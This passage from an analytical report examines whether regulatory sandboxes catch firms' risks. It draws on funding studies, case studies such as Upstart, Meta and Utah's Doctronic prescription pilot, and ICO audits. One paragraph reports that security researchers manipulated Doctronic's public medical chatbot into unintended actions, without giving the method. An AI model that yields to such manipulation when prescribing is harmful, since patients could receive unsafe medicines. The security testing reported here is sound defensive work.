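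In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry* (2020), Goo and Heo compared nine countries that had adopted sandboxes with nine that had not. In the countries with sandboxes, total investment in fintech ventures rose by 37.7% on average and the average investment by 86.4%, but the number of deals did not change significantly. The sample is small, and governments choose whether to adopt a sandbox. Only 11 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area have one, according to *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026). A government that adopts one may also be courting fintech investors in other ways.

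### What investors may be paying for

Cornelli and colleagues considered whether entering a sandbox might attract money by bringing publicity, by reassuring investors about the firm's quality, or by making regulation cheaper and less uncertain. They found support for the last two. Small and young firms, which outsiders find hardest to judge, gained most. Firms also attracted more first-time investors and more from the United States. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less, perhaps because they needed a case officer's advice less. They found no support for publicity as the whole explanation, but conceded that it could help small firms in particular by making investors aware of them.

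The timing suggests that investors respond to admission itself. Funding rose in the first quarter after entry, and when the team left out the first year, the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant. So many of the new investors must have committed their money before the six-month test ended.

According to Allen, the journal version acknowledges that selection could act as a "stamp of approval". The consultancy Deloitte (2018) found that greater credibility in the market was among firms' main reasons for applying. But when the FCA admits a firm, much of what it knows about the risks comes from the firm's application. An investor who takes admission as proof that the product is safe may therefore be relying on the firm's own account of those risks.

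Acceptance into the sandbox still has some value as a signal to investors, because the FCA turns away most applicants and its case officers add safeguards. Investors who lost money on sandbox firms would also learn to give acceptance less weight. But that could take years, and the 2020 study's data end in mid-2019, only weeks after the fifth group of firms entered.

### Harm is missing from the results

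Together, the studies cover funding, survival, patents, company size and the arrival of new firms, but none covers harm to consumers, misconduct or risks that emerged late. The measures used by the sandbox's promoters also omit these outcomes. The ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* says that 60% of firms that completed testing made "positive progress", which includes raising money, finding partners, launching products and winning recognition in the industry.

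Cornelli and colleagues write that their results "do not necessarily imply that sandboxes are unambiguously welfare-enhancing" and that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability.

Better funding could make a missed risk more harmful. If the automated advice app that fails people with irregular incomes attracts investors because it was in the sandbox, it will reach more of those people before anyone notices the fault. Survival is also a poor sign of safety, because a company can stay in business for years with a fault its customers haven't noticed. But a well-funded firm can also afford better testing and more compliance staff, so the funding results don't show whether participants are safer or more dangerous.

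No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used complaints or enforcement records to compare rates of harm inside and outside a sandbox. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) still describes a "dearth of empirical research" on what sandboxes achieve. Yu and Cho's *Fintech Pilot Programs and Digital Innovation* (2025) uses 26,746 annual observations of listed companies to study a related policy, China's fintech pilot programmes, but it measures innovation by how often digital terms appear in annual reports. A 2025 study of Canadian crypto sandboxes by the law professor Douglas Sarro, which Allen discusses, follows how regulators handled risks to customers but does not compare rates of harm.

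### A study that could find missed risks

Such a study would need to compare participants, refused applicants, and firms in the same line of business that never applied. Refused applicants also chose to come forward, so comparing them with participants removes much of the difference that comes from firms' own decisions about whether to apply. Academics cannot easily identify refused applicants, but the FCA knows who they are and could link their names to its own records.

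Start-ups often seek money before they enter a sandbox, but many have no customers until they test, so researchers could not simply copy the before-and-after method to study complaints. A regulator with enough applicants could instead draw lots among equally suitable firms, and later differences between the winners and the losers would then reflect only the scheme and chance. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, a separate scheme, had that much demand, with 132 applications and 23 firms supported. Without a lottery, researchers could compare firms refused in a busy year with similar firms accepted in a quieter one. The FCA's main sandbox accepted a far smaller share of applicants in 2025/26 than in the year before, when fewer firms applied, so some of the firms it refused in 2025/26 probably resemble firms it accepted a year earlier.

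The outcomes could include justified complaints, compensation, serious system failures and enforcement action. Researchers would have to divide them by the number of customers, because participants that raise more money may grow faster and attract more complaints for that reason alone. Enforcement records are also a flawed measure because a regulator may find more wrong with a firm it already knows. To correct for this, independent examiners could run the same checks on a random sample from each group.

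Harm rates would show whether participants turned out safer. To find what the scheme missed, researchers would also have to check whether each later problem appeared in the regulator's file. If examiners found 20 faults among participants and the files recorded only 8, the scheme would have missed 60% of the faults now known. Dated test results and internal messages could then show whether the firms had known about the other 12 and withheld them, or hadn't noticed them. A regulator might obtain those records in an investigation, but few firms would give them to an academic.

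Thailand's central bank already requires sandbox participants to report system errors and consumer complaints during and after the test, according to *Creating a unique mobile financial services framework for Myanmar* (2019). For comparison, researchers would need the same information from firms outside the sandbox.

The number of firms is a harder problem. Suppose that a share p₁ of outsiders cause serious harm and that a smaller share p₂ of participants do. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of firms needed in each group is roughly

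n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The study would need about 200 firms in each group to detect a scheme that halved the rate of serious harm from 20% to 10%, and about 900 if the rate fell from 5% to 2.5%. The FCA's sandbox has accepted roughly 200 firms in ten years. Several regulators could reach the larger number by pooling their records if they defined harm the same way. A single regulator would do better to study something more common than serious harm, such as the number of complaints per thousand customers.

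## Cases in which a participant's risk came to light

Nobody has counted the risks that voluntary schemes miss, but in a few cases a lawsuit, an outside test or a public collapse has exposed a problem with a participant's product. In several of these cases, the firm had raised the risk or the regulator knew of it from elsewhere, but one or both of them underestimated it.

### Crypto trading platforms in Canada

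People who trade cryptoassets online often leave their money and assets with the platform, so they can lose everything if its managers are dishonest or careless. Canadian securities regulators relied heavily on sandboxes to work out how to supervise these platforms. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) examines how well this worked.

The platforms had a reason to apply because ordinary securities law broadly prohibited what they wanted to do. The regulators used existing powers to waive or change rules for one firm at a time, and attached conditions. Sarro concludes that the regulators reduced the most serious danger to customers, that managers would steal the assets or fail to look after them. Stockbrokers also hold their customers' assets, so the regulators knew what to ask.

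They did less well with risks that had no such precedent. Sarro found that they tended to act only when a risk resembled one they knew from the traditional securities sector, or after it had harmed consumers badly enough to draw public attention to their inaction. Consistent with Sarro's account, the regulators announced in April 2023, five months after the exchange FTX collapsed, that certain unregistered platforms had signed stricter undertakings (Bozzato and Pardoe 2023, *Crypto-Asset Trading Platforms React to Increased Scrutiny and New Guidance*).

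The sandbox also had no clear end. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were operating under individual waivers, and many had nominally left the sandbox long before. The terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation. Regulators also tolerated stablecoin trading during 2023 and 2024, although their public statements suggested that the terms did not allow it. Customers and competitors could not have told from the terms which risks regulators were actually controlling.

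None of this shows that a platform in the sandbox hid anything, since a regulator can be slow to act on a risk that a firm has fully described. The clearest Canadian case of concealment, QuadrigaCX, was outside the schemes. It collapsed in 2019 after its founder had defrauded customers, and it had never registered with a securities regulator. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Regulatory takeaways* from that collapse warn that many platforms are unregistered and maintain that they need not register. These platforms belong to the group that Allen said sandboxes teach regulators nothing about.

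### Upstart and the price of a degree

In September 2017, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter to Upstart, an online lending platform whose model uses an applicant's education and job history as well as ordinary credit records. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFPB's First No-Action Letter* (2017), Upstart wanted to clarify that the model did not violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. Upstart therefore raised the risk of discrimination with the CFPB before its critics did.

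The letter covered only that law. In return, the CFPB required regular reports on lending and compliance. Upstart also agreed to compare its model with a hypothetical traditional model that used ordinary credit data and no machine learning.

The CFPB published some of the results in August 2019, in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional one, and the average annual interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals rose 23% to 29% in every race, ethnicity and sex group that Upstart tested. Upstart also reported no disparities for minority, female or older applicants that called for further analysis under its plan. The CFPB had not repeated the analysis itself.

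Six months later the Student Borrower Protection Center, an American advocacy group, published its own test, *Educational Redlining* (2020). Its researchers used Upstart's public rate tool to request quotes for invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. Each was a 24-year-old analyst in New York with a salary of $50,000 and savings of $5,000 who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt. The Center highlighted three results, including those for Howard, a historically Black university, and New Mexico State, which serves many Hispanic students.

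| University on the application | Annual rate | Origination fee | Total cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,287 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard applicant would have paid about $3,500 more than the New York University applicant over five years, but only $583 more on a three-year loan.

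Upstart's co-founder Paul Gu replied in *Upstart's Commitment to Fair Lending* that one person had applied 26 times over two and a half months, misstating his education each time. Gu said that changes in the applicant's credit report had affected the rates and that the Center had picked the three results that suited its argument. He added that the model used groups of similar schools, not individual ones, and that Upstart's own quarterly tests covered millions of real applicants. The Center had written that its findings were consistent across its invented applicants, but it had not printed all 26 quotes, so readers could not check either account.

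Gu's objections weaken the Center's figures but don't settle the dispute, because Upstart and the Center could both be right. Upstart tested whether applicants did better under its model than under a traditional one, while the Center tested whether Upstart offered two similar applicants the same price. Gu said that graduates of schools such as Howard got rates 18% lower than the traditional model would have given them. If that discount applied to the Center's Howard applicant, the traditional rate would have been about 26%. The applicant would have saved nearly five percentage points by going to Upstart and still paid about five points more than the applicant from New York University.

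The Center noted this weakness in the CFPB's published results at the time. After questioning Upstart, a group of Democratic senators reached a similar view in *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, a review released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. It reported that Upstart sorted colleges into eight groups by their students' average admission test scores, with 999 colleges in the lowest group and 7 in the highest. The senators recommended that the CFPB end the letter and not renew it.

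In an article for the Center, Welbeck and Kaufman (2020) used public data to work out which groups the historically Black colleges were in. Only two of the 53 with published scores were in the upper four groups, and Howard had been the only one when the Center released its test. Upstart had told the senators that it did not collect information on the demographics of schools. This may be an example of an unnoticed detail within a known risk, since a firm that doesn't check which colleges are in which group won't see the pattern. But Upstart could also have seen the pattern and thought it irrelevant, because its own tests showed minority applicants gaining overall.

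The CFPB renewed the letter in November 2020. The following month Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor. The firm's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), takes no position on the Center's test, which used a different method from the monitor's and was done without access to the model.

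Relman Colfax found no quantitative evidence that any single variable stood in for race, national origin, sex or age. But it found that the model approved Black applicants at a meaningfully lower rate, and it identified an alternative that would probably have narrowed the gap. It stressed that such gaps are not unusual in credit models and do not prove a violation. Differences in interest rates were too small to require further review under its method. Upstart had stopped using average admission test scores to group colleges before the monitoring began.

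Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations from the monitor, Relman Colfax, but rejected one on how to judge an alternative model. Relman Colfax held that a lender should adopt a fairer model if its accuracy is within the existing model's margin of error, such as when the existing model scores 80, give or take 2, and the fairer one scores 79. Upstart argued that this would make its models unacceptably less accurate. Relman Colfax was not persuaded but accepted that a court might reject its approach.

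The letter ended in 2022 at Upstart's request. Its terms required Upstart to notify the CFPB before making significant changes to its model, and that April the company announced that it wanted to add many new variables. The CFPB needed time to study them, and Upstart preferred to give up the letter so that it could change the model without waiting. Upstart's bank partners were by then making 1.3 million loans a year, worth $11.8 billion. The CFPB therefore stopped getting advance notice of changes to a widely used model when Upstart was about to change it.

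Nothing in this history shows that Upstart concealed a risk. It raised the subject of discrimination, reported results, announced its new variables and later gave an outside monitor its data. The CFPB's mistake was to publish a comparison that the firm had run using a benchmark that could not reveal differences between Upstart's customers. If the CFPB had asked for approval rates and prices for similar applicants from different colleges, it could have examined the issue before an advocacy group did.

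### Payactiv and the end of the American schemes

The CFPB also ran a sandbox. In December 2020 it approved a Payactiv product that lets workers draw earned wages before payday. The approval protected Payactiv from liability under federal lending law for the product as the company had described it.

In 2022 the CFPB warned Payactiv that it might withdraw its approval because the company's public statements wrongly suggested that the CFPB endorsed it. Payactiv then asked to end the arrangement so that it could change its fees quickly, and the CFPB agreed. The CFPB did not announce finding a fault in the product.

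The CFPB knew that firms might present its letters as endorsements. Its 2019 post on Upstart stated that neither the letter nor the post endorsed the company or its products. Firms still had an incentive to present the letters that way, since a company gains more by advertising a regulator's approval than by repeating the limits of that approval.

In September 2022 the CFPB ended its no-action letter and sandbox policies. It had concluded that they did not achieve their aim of encouraging innovation that benefits consumers, and that they fell short on transparency and outside involvement. The Upstart case supports the criticism about transparency and outside involvement, because the people who questioned Upstart's rates had no part in its agreement with the CFPB and had to apply for loans to find out how its model treated them.

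### A prescription chatbot in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system handle routine prescription refills on its own, according to MedCity News (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York start-up, and patients with chronic conditions use it online. Utah admitted the company to a programme that temporarily relaxes certain rules.

Doctronic brought evidence from its own study, released in July 2025. Its system reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care telehealth cases, and its treatment plan matched theirs in 99%. The figures impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports. But an urgent-care patient arrives with a new complaint, while someone renewing a prescription may have developed a new condition, started another drug or begun to misuse the medicine, so a high score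 in urgent care is weak evidence of how well the system handles renewals.

The state added safeguards. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a list of 190 common medicines that leaves out painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the system can renew prescriptions in that class on its own. The system must refer uncertain cases to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) requires the company to keep its security measures up to date and waives no cybersecurity law.

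In March 2026 the security company Mindgard reported that its researchers had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into doing things its makers had not intended. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) quotes Mindgard's Aaron Portnoy, who called such systems "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career". The researchers tested the public chatbot, not the version in the Utah pilot, which has extra restrictions. They argued that a weakness in the underlying system could still matter if those restrictions failed. Doctronic replied that it continually tests its system against attacks and welcomes reports from researchers.

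The doctors' review might not have found this weakness, because it compares the system's decisions with a doctor's mostly for patients who answer honestly, which an attacker would not do. The early results therefore do not rebut Mindgard's point. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, but Utah's AI office has started an independent review.

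In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also questioned whether Doctronic has enough information about each patient. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office considered allowing renewals only when Doctronic has access to the patient's existing health record from an in-person provider. It compared the benefits of that access with what doctors usually know when they renew a prescription. By July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting alarm about the pilot among doctors, lawyers and public health experts.

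Everyone involved knew that people might try to deceive the system. Becker's Hospital Review had mentioned that patients with substance use disorders might try, and excluding painkillers limits the damage they could do. Mindgard deceived the public chatbot easily, which suggests that Doctronic had underestimated the problem there. We don't know whether Doctronic had noticed these particular weaknesses or whether the pilot has them too.

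### The question Meta asked and the one a user asked

Advertisers want to know whether people who see an advertisement later buy the product. Websites often find out by tracking people with cookies. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is developing an alternative called Privacy Preserving Attribution, and it took part in the ICO's sandbox with the design from July 2024 to April 2025.

The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2025) describes the design. The user's device records that an advertisement appeared and later matches it to a purchase. The system then splits the encrypted result into two sets of random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two independent organisations, known as helper parties, so that neither can read the result alone. The helper parties jointly add up results from many people and mix in random noise, and the advertiser receives only the totals.

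Meta and the ICO agreed to examine five questions: how the design operated, whether the rules on storing information on people's devices applied, whether the data counted as personal at each stage, how to balance privacy against useful statistics, and how to govern the helper parties. These were hard questions, and some of the answers went against Meta.

The ICO told Meta that the device rules applied, so the system would need users' consent. An exception covers storage that is strictly necessary for a service, but the ICO judges necessity from the user's point of view, and users do not need ad measurement. The ICO also expected the data to be personal until the helper parties had combined it. Only the final totals might be anonymous, and only under several conditions. Meta had asked whether its data would be anonymous, while some organisations in the ICO's pilot had wrongly assumed that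 scrambled data was.

The ICO's staff also went beyond those questions, particularly in the work on governance. They asked what would happen if the two helper parties merged, since one company would then hold both halves of the data. They warned that an advertiser could single a person out by repeatedly putting them in a chosen category, and that websites under common ownership might pool what they learned. They also pointed out that some browsers might choose weak privacy settings. Meta had itself raised a similar risk, that a website could split into several smaller ones to get more data than the limits allowed. It is unclear from the published account whether Meta had already thought of the merger before the ICO raised it.

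The ICO was reviewing Meta's descriptions of designs that were still changing, not a working system. The plan did not cover which organisations would be legally responsible for the data, and the governance arrangements were at such an early stage that the ICO had seen no documents on the proposed accreditation of users. The review would not have found faults that appear only when browsers and advertisers use the system.

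While this work was under way, Meta was defending a court case about a different part of its advertising business. Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner, had noticed pregnancy advertisements on Facebook before she had shared the news that she was pregnant. She objected to Facebook's use of her data to target advertisements, arguing that this was direct marketing, which people have a right to refuse. Meta replied that it aimed advertisements at groups of at least 100 people, not individuals, according to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2025).

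The ICO intervened to help the court with the law, and in its written position it agreed with O'Carroll that Meta was processing her data for direct marketing and that she had an absolute right to object. The parties settled on 21 March 2025, when Meta agreed to stop using her data to target advertisements at her. Her solicitor told Computer Weekly that the settlement left the court with no ruling to make. In the ICO's *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025), a spokesperson promised to keep engaging with Meta on the issue.

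Meta's sandbox question was how to measure advertising with less tracking. O'Carroll asked whether people can refuse targeted advertising at all, which affects far more of Meta's present business. Meta had a commercial reason to bring its own question to the ICO but little reason to bring hers. It was not hiding her question, which was already before a court and covered by the ICO's published guidance. The ICO had made online tracking a priority and agreed to the sandbox plan, and it dealt with O'Carroll's question in court, where she had raised it.

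Allen is concerned that a regulator may become a "cheerleader" for the firms in its sandbox and adopt their view of the world. In this case, the ICO argued against Meta in court while Meta was a participant, and then published a report with a conclusion Meta disliked. One case cannot rule out this risk, especially as the ICO praised Meta's interest in privacy technology in the same report, but it does show that a regulator can advise a company on one matter and oppose it on another.

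That independence may discourage other companies from asking the ICO hard questions in public, since they may conclude that doing so can leave them worse off. *Meta questions UK ICO's stance after cookie-alternative analysis* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that Meta expressed disappointment with the report and argued that a sandbox should promote innovation and not just provide compliance advice. Meta said it would continue developing the system with other technology companies.

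### A gap in Norwegian law

NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, wanted to use machine learning to predict which people on sick leave would still need follow-up two months later. It suspected that it was holding unnecessary meetings, which took up the time of employers, doctors, its own advisers and the people on leave. It asked Datatilsynet's sandbox whether such predictions would be lawful, and how to make them fair and open.

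NAV had a legal basis for using the predictions to help its advisers decide who needed a meeting, but it was uncertain whether it could use people's records to build the algorithm. According to *NAV*, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority's summary of the project, Norwegian laws that allow public bodies to process personal data are seldom worded to cover AI development. The authority concluded that NAV would need a clear basis in legislation to develop the model further.

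The project also exposed a conflict between fairness and privacy. To check whether the model discriminates against a group, NAV may need information that the model does not use, such as people's ethnicity. Collecting it would mean processing more sensitive data to protect the people concerned. A team that kept the data to a minimum could therefore miss discrimination while believing it was following good practice.

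An inspection would probably have revealed less. An inspector who found that NAV had used records without a legal basis could have ordered it to stop, and other agencies would have learned that NAV had broken a rule. Because NAV asked before it went further, Datatilsynet could treat the problem as one for lawmakers and describe it for every public body with similar plans. However, NAV was well suited to a voluntary scheme because, as a welfare agency, it has no competitors and little to lose by admitting that the law is unclear.

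### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the main risks by what the firm and the regulator appear to have known. Several entries are judgements, because few people outside a firm can tell what its managers knew.

| Case | What came to light | Who found or raised it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian crypto platforms | Newer risks that regulators tackled only after public harm | Customers and the public | Probably known but misjudged |
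| Upstart | Higher quotes for some graduates (disputed), and lower approval rates for Black applicants | An advocacy group, then an independent monitor | Known but misjudged |
| Payactiv | Publicity that implied an official endorsement | The CFPB | Known but misjudged |
| Doctronic | A public chatbot that was easy to manipulate | Outside security researchers | Known but misjudged in general; the specific weaknesses may have been unnoticed |
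| Meta, consent | The need for users' consent | The ICO, in answer to Meta's question | Known; Meta had asked |
| Meta, helper parties | The danger that the two organisations might merge | The ICO | Possibly unnoticed |
| NAV | No clear legal basis for developing the model | NAV and Datatilsynet together | Probably unnoticed until the project began |

The most common type is a known risk that someone misjudged. Upstart told the CFPB about the risk of discrimination, and Utah's pilot had rules for security and deception. In both cases the regulator had identified the right risk but relied on the firm's own evidence to assess it. A more candid firm would not have solved that problem, because someone had to run a different test, such as comparing two similar borrowers or attacking the chatbot.

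No participant clearly withheld a risk it knew about. The only clear concealment was at QuadrigaCX, which never joined a scheme. The lack of clear cases among participants is weak evidence that they are honest, because a successfully hidden risk would not appear among the known cases. Nobody appears to have published the dated test results or internal messages that could show what these firms knew when they spoke to the regulator.

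Nor can a list of cases show how often schemes miss a risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 projects contain a serious risk that the regulator missed. Journalists, litigants and researchers expose 10 of those, and regulators publicise 10 of the other 900 as successes. Someone who collected all 20 published cases would find a missed risk in half of them, although the true figure is one in ten. In general,

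odds of a missed risk among published cases = odds among all projects × (a / b)

where a is the chance that a project with a missed risk becomes public and b is the chance that any other project does. Here the true odds are 1 to 9, a is 10% and b is about 1.1%, so a/b is 9 and the odds in the list are even. Nobody knows a or b for real schemes. Both probably depend on the size of the company, since a researcher will more readily test a lender with a million customers than a start-up with fifty, and on whether the regulator publishes exit reports.

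## What regulators find when they choose whom to examine

Examining firms that did not approach the regulator allows a comparison that individual cases do not. The ICO has run a sandbox and also audited companies in two industries. In American environmental law, researchers have compared the violations companies report themselves with those officials find.

### The same questions for every company

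Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO audited companies that make AI tools for recruitment. The tools searched databases for suitable candidates, scored CVs, or judged candidates from games or interview transcripts. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), auditors read each company's policies and design documents and interviewed its privacy and technical staff. They covered the same ten areas at every company, including security, data retention, accuracy and bias. A company that had never thought about bias would therefore still have had to answer questions about it, whereas an applicant to the ICO's sandbox chooses which problem to bring.

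To check their tools for bias, several providers guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. The ICO found that the guesses were too inaccurate for this purpose. The guesses also counted as special category data, which needs an extra legal justification that the providers had not always identified. Candidates often did not know that providers were making these guesses. A provider that believed it was reducing discrimination would have had little reason to ask a regulator about this.

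Auditors found other faults by comparing companies' documents with their practice. One provider said in its privacy notice that it would keep candidates' profiles for only a year. But the year restarted whenever new information arrived, so the company kept most of its database indefinitely. If it had applied to the sandbox, it would probably have given the same one-year figure on its form. Another provider had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on the tool being "at least better than random".

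The auditors made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. The companies also rated the audits 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding of the main privacy risks in their tools, which suggests that they had missed many of those risks. The rating is weak evidence, though, because a company has a motive to tell an auditor that a problem came as a surprise.

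It is less clear how much the companies changed. The ICO (2024) announced that it had followed up and confirmed that the companies had implemented its recommended actions. But according to its full report, it returned only to certain companies with significant outstanding risks, and it confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards" implementing the recommendations.

### Twenty-eight suppliers to schools

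The ICO next audited companies that supply software to schools, such as systems for managing pupils' records, behaviour and lessons. The ICO's *Edtech examined* (2026) covers its audits of 28 providers in 2024 and 2025. Mills & Reeve's *Edtech* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes them as a representative sample of providers widely used in schools. The auditors read documents and watched demonstrations of the products.

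Another law firm's account, by Leiu, in *ICO spotlight on Edtech*, gives the share of providers with each failing.

| Failing | Share of the 28 providers |
|---|---|
| Incomplete records of how they used personal data | almost 90% |
| Privacy information too vague | around 80% |
| Could not show how they had built privacy into the product | nearly 80% |
| Poor recording or reporting of data breaches | over 70% |
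| Acted as controllers for some uses of data, usually without realising | almost 70% |
| Contracts with schools lacked required detail | around 70% |
| Unclear or unjustified retention periods | around 70% |
| No meaningful checks on subcontractors | around half |
| No impact assessment | over 40% |

Most providers thought they were only processors, handling data on a school's instructions. Many also used pupils' data for their own purposes, such as developing new features or training AI, which made them controllers with wider duties for those uses. Those who missed this often had not identified a lawful basis for the extra uses or assessed the risks to children.

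Over 40% of these providers had not done an impact assessment, often because they wrongly believed they were only processors. This helps explain why so few organisations consult the ICO before a high-risk use of data, since the duty to consult begins with that assessment.

Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection* reports that some providers learned only during the audits that their subcontractors' terms allowed the subcontractors to keep children's data for AI training. One provider had sold anonymised pupil profiles to education researchers, and whether it had overlooked a problem is less clear. It must have known about the sales, but it may not have seen them as a matter for the regulator.

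The ICO made 596 recommendations, about 21 for each provider, and the companies accepted 98% of them. The total does not measure danger. Many of the failings concerned records, contracts and notices, which an audit that relies heavily on documents will tend to find. Security was generally good, and the ICO received no evidence that the failings had harmed children.

### What the sandbox had already taught the ICO

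Several of the audit findings resembled mistakes made by organisations in the ICO's sandbox pilot, which had confused controllers with processors and thought that scrambled data was anonymous. The auditors found that most of the school suppliers had also confused controllers with processors, and that one had "anonymised" data that someone could still link back to individuals.

The recruitment companies had created sensitive data by guessing people's ethnicity, and the Betting and Gaming Council, a gambling trade body, had brought a similar problem to the sandbox. It wanted gambling operators to share details of customers who could not control their betting. A name and date of birth are not sensitive in themselves, but the ICO concluded that putting someone on such a list disclosed information about their health.

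A small group of volunteers can reveal a mistake that is common among firms that never volunteer. If 70% of all firms make a mistake and sandbox participants are only half as likely to make it, there is still a 99.8% chance that at least one of 14 projects will make it. But the sandbox could not have shown the ICO that almost 70% of school suppliers had misunderstood their role. That figure matters when a regulator is deciding whether to publish a case study or write a binding code. The government plans a statutory code for educational technology that will draw on the audits.

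The audits also covered subjects outside the main themes the ICO drew from its 14 later sandbox projects. Those themes were joint control, transparency, lawful basis, children's privacy, anonymisation and collecting no more data than necessary. The recruitment auditors examined accuracy and bias in every company. One sandbox participant, Good With, was developing an app that would use AI to give 18- to 24-year-olds a "financial readiness score", meant to give them fairer access to financial products. The ICO's summary of the projects covers how Good With should explain the score and handle sensitive information that users typed in unprompted, but not whether the score would be equally accurate for different groups.

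Other differences arise because sandbox products are often still in development. A product with no users has had no data breaches to record, and nobody can tell whether the firm deletes data on time. But a firm in a sandbox can correct its design before anyone uses the product. FlyingBinary had planned to make data sharing with a clinician compulsory for its most seriously ill patients. After discussing this with the ICO, it redesigned the service so that all sharing was off by default. Some of the school suppliers had already launched products with non-essential features switched on.

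The two groups worked in different industries and on products at different stages. Those differences, rather than who chose the questions, may explain some of the gap between the sandbox's themes and the auditors' findings.

### Audits by consent

The companies in both audit programmes had agreed to take part. The ICO can carry out compulsory audits but mostly works by consent, so a provider with something to hide could have refused.

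The importance of refusals depends on how many there were. Suppose that 12 of the 28 school suppliers had no impact assessment, which is 43%, and that another seven companies had refused an audit. If all seven had done an assessment, the share without one would be 12 out of 35, or 34%. If none of them had, it would be 19 out of 35, or 54%. In general, if a regulator examines a share r of the firms it selected and finds a problem in a share m of those, then

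m × r ≤ true rate among the selected firms ≤ m × r + (1 − r)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − r, the share of firms that the regulator did not examine. With seven refusals, the gap is 20 percentage points. If 100 of 10,000 firms join a voluntary scheme, it is 99 points, so without further assumptions the regulator learns almost nothing about how common a problem is. The limits apply only to the firms selected. They apply to a whole industry only if the selected group is representative.

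Refusing an audit is also riskier for a firm than staying out of a sandbox, because the regulator can see that the firm has declined an invitation, as Grossman's buyer can see that a box has no label. The firm also knows that the ICO could compel an audit. Audits by consent therefore meet some of the conditions for full disclosure that voluntary schemes do not.

Companies were also assured of confidentiality. Each received its own report, according to the law firm Freeths' *The ICO's EdTech audit*, and the ICO has not named the 28 providers. In response to one information request, *IC-393131-T1Y4* (2025), it withheld the names and results of the 2024 audits. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to be audited, but it means a head teacher cannot find out whether the school's own software was among the worst. The ICO is continuing to work for up to 12 months with the 12 providers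 whose risks it considered highest.

In a later project, the ICO chose only the subject, and employers volunteered to take part. More than 30 discussed how they used automation in hiring, and the ICO published its findings as *Recruitment rewired* in March 2026. The ICO calls this voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation". It still concluded that many employers that automate recruitment probably make some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Such decisions require extra legal safeguards, and the evidence suggested that these were often missing. An employer that thought a person was making its decisions would not have asked about those safeguards. With so few volunteers, the ICO cannot tell how common the problem is, and employers with worse practices may have preferred not to talk.

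### A company that never asked

Regulators also need a reason to examine an industry. After the school audits, the children's rights charity 5Rights pointed out in *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children’s data in education technology* that academic researchers had highlighted the same failings several years earlier. The ICO chose which companies to examine, but researchers had already shown that the industry deserved attention.

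Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from websites and social media into a database. Its customers can upload a picture of a stranger and look for a match. The public learned how the business worked in January 2020, when Kashmir Hill described it in the New York Times, drawing partly on documents that American police had released under public records laws. The ICO and its Australian counterpart opened a joint investigation that July. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

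Clearview replied that the ICO had no jurisdiction over it. A tribunal agreed, but the Upper Tribunal found for the ICO in October 2025. The judges' summary in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) describes the case as one about the reach of data protection law. Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company argued its technology does not monitor people's behaviour, which is one of the grounds on which the law can apply to a foreign firm. It also argued that an order to delete the data could end its business. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the campaign group Privacy International argued that serving foreign police forces did not exempt Clearview.

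Clearview is one of the firms that Allen thinks sandboxes miss, because it says the law does not apply to it. An investigation did reach Clearview, but only after a journalist exposed the business. More than four years after the ICO fined Clearview, the two were still in court over whether the ICO could impose the fine.

### Violations that companies report and violations that officials find

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a policy of rewarding companies that report their own violations, and it also records the violations it finds by other means. One part of its fines recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other, the gravity component, punishes the violation.

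Under the Audit Policy, which the EPA adopted in 1995, a company can escape the whole gravity component if it:

- discovers the violation through a systematic programme of checking itself;
- discloses it within 21 days, before the government or a private claimant has raised it;
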